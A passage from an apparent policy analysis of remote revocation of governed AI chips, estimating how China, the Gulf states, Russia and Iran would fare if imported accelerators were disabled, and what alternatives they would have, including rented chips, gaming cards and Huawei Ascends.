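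Beijing has motives besides fear of revocation, and they may matter more. In 2015, long before anyone proposed offline licensing, it made self-sufficiency in chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan. Shutting out Nvidia also helps Huawei, whether or not the H20 has a backdoor.

### How Chinese AI fared under restriction

Chinese companies have built good models during four years of export controls, but some of their success came from chips they bought before the controls tightened. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s. V3 came out in December 2024, 14 months after Nvidia had to stop selling that chip to China. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, also bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. CSIS attributes DeepSeek's success largely to the gaps in the first round of controls. If the H800s had been governed chips and Washington had revoked them in October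 2023 instead of just banning new sales, DeepSeek could not have trained V3 on them.

Complaints of shortage have continued. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a trip to several leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, concludes that lack of computing power is holding them back, and mentions an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much as the entire Chinese AI industry. Companies lobbying for more chips have a reason to exaggerate, but prices also suggest a shortage. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China (about $900,000), three times the price a year earlier, and a Blackwell server cost more than 20 million. Beijing caused part of this shortage, since it could have let in the chips from Hong Kong.

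Despite the shortage, Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Epoch AI also found that since January the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

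Some comparisons suggest an even smaller gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of tests of front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see), and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the race reset. But K3 did much worse in government tests of hacking, so the coding result is weak evidence of its overall ability. Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). A gap of a few percent can still take many months to close, particularly on tests where all the best models score highly.

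In the most recent estimate, dated 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. He blamed export controls, Chinese chips and software that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

Distillation is one reason why the lag between Chinese and American models is an unreliable guide to what China could do with fewer chips. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own chips, talent and data and a part that comes from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. A revocation that reached smuggled chips would remove some of the second part, but Chinese laboratories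 could keep learning from American models as long as they had access to them.

A rough calculation shows why a large loss of computing power might add only a few months to the lag. In early 2025 CSIS cited Epoch AI's estimates that algorithms were improving threefold a year and computing resources were growing 4.6-fold. Multiplied together, these rates give almost 14-fold annual growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. At that rate, a seven-month lag means having a little over a fifth of the leader's effective computing power. Halving China's computing power would add about three months to the lag, and cutting it by nine tenths would add about ten and a half.

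Those figures are based on the assumptions that training capacity falls in proportion to the total stock of chips and that China's computing power grows as fast as America's after the loss. The second assumption is too favorable to China, because Nvidia makes far more computing power each year than Huawei can. So the lag would probably be about three months longer at the start and keep growing.

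## States without their own chip industry

China would keep about half of its onshore computing power if every imported chip stopped working, because it also makes its own chips. Most states make none, so the share of onshore computing power they would lose is g, the fraction of imported computing power that comes from working governed chips. They also have no chip factories, so their recovery would depend on what others will sell or rent to them.

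### Large new fleets in the Gulf

In November 2025 the United States allowed G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, or the equivalent in other chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that is up to about 87,500 H100e for each company.

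That was generous compared with a Biden administration rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. Under that rule, most countries, including these two, could each have imported only about 50,000 H100s in total by the end of 2027, unless their companies met strict security standards. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converts that limit to about 13,200 GB300s, using the performance measure in American export rules.

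Deliveries have been slow. By July 2026 only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Humain had received at least some of its chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services were reportedly using them. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* describes another Emirati company's chips, but Aleria's expansion includes an American data centre, so some of them may not be in the UAE.

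The Emirati chip stock could soon grow much larger. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the campus's first two buildings, which have 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete. Just Security estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre holds 35,000 GB300s, so these buildings could hold about 175,000 H100e. They are the first part of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that could hold 875,000 H100e, nearly as much as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. The whole campus is meant to reach five gigawatts, enough for about 4.4 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Google, the largest owner of AI chips, has about 5 million.

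The later stages are less certain. After Iranian attacks on the Gulf, Emirati officials began planning to spread the rest of the campus across several sites, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Humain plans more than six gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, but الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that it is initially trying to raise $2.5 billion. By comparison, Stargate UAE's single gigawatt costs $30 billion.

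### Who controls the Gulf's chips

The UAE got access to American chips by agreeing in 2025 to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. When the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Humain that November, it also required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and it checks that they comply (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). G42 said it would run its chips under a compliance system approved under American guidelines (Middle East AI News, *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*).

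In July 2026 a US rule for the UAE, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), removed the need for export licences for advanced chips for Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and a list of American companies. Other Emirati companies still need licences. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) notes that these include state-owned corporations. Just Security says the change removed the security conditions on G42's earlier shipments. Saudi Arabia did not receive a similar exemption.

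G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. This condition could give Washington more power over the chips than the old reporting rules did, because Washington can give orders directly to an American company. OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners already take part in Stargate UAE. If Washington told them to stop serving Emirati customers, the UAE could lose access to AI running on its own soil even though the chips still worked.

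The UAE could respond by seizing the data centres, though it would have trouble running them without the American companies' staff and software. Revocation would matter most after a seizure, because governed chips would soon stop working while ungoverned chips would keep running.

The published conditions cover who may have the chips and how securely they must keep them, so the governed share, g, is probably close to zero in the Gulf today. It could rise much faster there than in China. If the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE used ungoverned chips and the remaining 800 used governed ones, a revocation could stop about 80 percent of the cluster. In China, after three years of governed imports at the 2025 smuggling rate, a revocation could stop only about 23 percent of the onshore stock.

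### Small fleets in Russia and Iran

Russia's known stock is about 10,000 H100e, compared with 175,000 approved for the two Gulf companies. Yandex's 3,800 A100s equal about 1,200 H100e, and the servers that came through India could hold up to 8,900 H100s. The true total is probably higher, since Sberbank has its own machines and other smuggling routes may exist. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes a plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030 with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s each, but the plan is weak evidence of what Russia has now.

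Iran's stock is harder to estimate. American rules bar it from buying advanced chips, so it has to rely on intermediaries, and no reliable public count exists of the chips they have delivered. Iran also has problems besides a lack of chips. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) writes that Western sanctions helped Iranian technology companies grow in the 2010s, until members of the elite seized them and many entrepreneurs gave up.

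Revocation could affect new governed chips in Russia and Iran, even smuggled ones, but not the older chips already there. As the older chips wore out, both countries would have to choose between governed chips, weaker ones and Chinese ones.

### Surviving servers and gaming cards

Seven or eight data-centre chips can run a large open-weight model, so even a small ungoverned reserve would be useful. Corvino's estimate for China implies that 300 million casual chatbot users need about 1,000 H100e running continuously. At that rate, Russia's whole population would need fewer than 500 running, or about 900 installed to allow for idle time. The UAE's 11 million people would need fewer than 70 installed.

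Russian companies already use open models heavily. Alibaba's Qwen processed 21 percent of tokens on Yandex's business platform in the first half of 2026, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5 percent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Yandex's own models processed 54 percent. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* reports that more companies are adapting open models and that developers are improving their algorithms to make up for scarce computing power.

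Sberbank also promotes smaller models. One of its executives, Vedyakhin, said that "users don't need billions of parameters", according to Euronext. This view suits a bank that can't get enough chips, but it is reasonable for his example, credit scoring, which doesn't require a general-purpose language model.

Consumer graphics cards could run many of these smaller models. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory and reads about 1.8 terabytes per second from it. Two of them can hold a 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight and generate up to about 100 tokens per second for one user. About 156,000 of these cards would match the combined memory speed of G42's 35,000 GB300s.

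Large models are much harder to run on gaming cards. LongCat 2.0 would need at least 26 cards to hold its weights and leave a little room for conversations. Those cards would exchange data at only about 64 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 between chips in Nvidia's best racks. These slow connections also make gaming cards poor for training large models. A supplier could also restrict how the cards are used, as Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limit suggests.

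### Renting chips in another country

A state can copy its models' weights to a foreign data centre within hours, so rented chips could quickly replace lost ones if their owners were willing to rent to it. But Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the US government had just revoked the state's access to chips, it would probably tell those companies not to rent to it.

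The supply of new chips is shrinking in Southeast Asia, which was an obvious alternative place to rent them. The November rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote access also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipments to Southeast Asia, The National reported in *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). The US was targeting Chinese developers, but other customers will also find fewer new chips to rent.

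A small state might still get enough computing power from abroad. If the United States applied the same threshold to the UAE as to Chinese companies, one foreign site could provide up to about 760 H100s without a licence. That is more than ten times the number needed for the whole Emirati population to use chatbots casually, but less than one percent of the number G42 had permission to buy.

Owning data centres abroad gives a state more security than renting them. Just Security reports that the Emirati investor MGX has put more money into a Paris data centre whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral. If its chips were governed, Washington could stop them too, but that would also hurt a French company. Foreign sites would be less suitable for secret work. Emirati officials have considered putting their most sensitive data, including military data, in facilities inside mountains.

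### Chinese accelerators

Huawei is the most likely alternative supplier of new chips, but it has sold few, if any, abroad. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Huawei had spent more than a year looking for foreign buyers without completing a deal. The table shows its known efforts to sell abroad up to September.

| Possible buyer | What Huawei could supply | Status when reported |
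|---|---|---|
| Gulf and Southeast Asian states, 2025 | About 2,000 of its second-best chips | No completed sale |
| Latin America, June 2026 | Ascend chips, number unknown | Under consideration |
| Egypt, August 2026 | 1,408 top Ascend 950s, plus 600 of these or older 910Bs | Bid submitted, US preparing a rival offer |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | Ascend 910Cs for a $494 million project | Under evaluation, nothing signed |

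The Egyptian order would provide about as much computing power as a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. That would be useful to a government that wants its own AI service, but would barely help one that had lost a chip fleet the size of G42's.

Huawei doesn't have enough chips for its customers at home. It recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, blaming a shortage of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre, which is half of the 320,000 Epoch expects Huawei to make this year. Reuters reported in May that Russia's Sberbank hoped to run its GigaChat model on Chinese chips, but was competing with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba for supplies.

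Beijing could still give foreign buyers priority for political reasons. The 1,408 chips in the Egyptian bid are less than half a percent of the 950DTs expected this year. Replacing Russia's known stock would take about 20,000 chips, which Huawei might be able to supply. But replacing G42's 35,000 GB300s would take 105,000 to 175,000 Ascends for inference alone, and replacing a fully built Stargate UAE would take 1 to 1.75 million, roughly Huawei's output for a year.

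Buying Huawei's Ascend chips in advance is risky too. Washington has warned that using the Ascend 910C anywhere could violate American export rules (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). The UAE would also be breaking its promise to cut AI ties with China, and might lose its American chips, the very loss it was trying to insure against. It could ignore both problems after a revocation, but by then it would have to wait behind Huawei's existing customers.

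### Why a state with less AI can have less to lose

Two hypothetical states each lose 80 percent of their computing power. The first had 10,000 H100e and needs 2,000 for the services it values. It keeps exactly 2,000, so those services continue. The second had 900,000 and needs 300,000. It keeps 180,000, ninety times as much as the first state, but has to shut down two fifths of its valued services.

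The second state is more capable before and after the revocation, but also more dependent. How well a state absorbs the loss depends on whether its remaining computing power covers what people have come to rely on. A state that never built much AI may absorb the loss easily, but only because it has already gone without the benefits.

Russia is closer to the first state. Kiselev describes GigaChat and similar projects as niche products mainly for the domestic market, especially the state. Losing them would inconvenience ministries and banks but would probably do little damage to the wider economy.

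The UAE is moving towards wide use of AI in government and business. OpenAI has signed agreements covering Abu Dhabi's energy companies, investment institutions and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. If a million people there used AI as heavily as Meta's employees do, they would need roughly 50,000 to 75,000 H100e, about a thousand times what casual use by the whole population would take.

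However, some of the Gulf's chips would serve customers elsewhere. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export. If most of the computing power served foreign customers, a partial revocation would cost the UAE income but might leave enough for its own hospitals and ministries. It would also deprive American companies of computing power they were counting on, which would give Washington a reason to hesitate.

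The war with Iran has shown that a sudden loss of computing capacity can last for months. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Repairing buildings in a war zone is different from replacing revoked chips, but both depend on foreign equipment and specialists. Many of the UAE's AI workers might leave in a crisis, since only about 15 percent were educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia, according to a report cited by Just Security.

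Russia's low dependence may not last either. Meduza reports that token use by customers of Cloud.ru, one of the country's main business platforms, grew 18-fold in less than eight months, according to what the company told Kommersant. If Russian companies build AI into their daily work, losing even a small fleet of chips could soon do much more damage than it would today.
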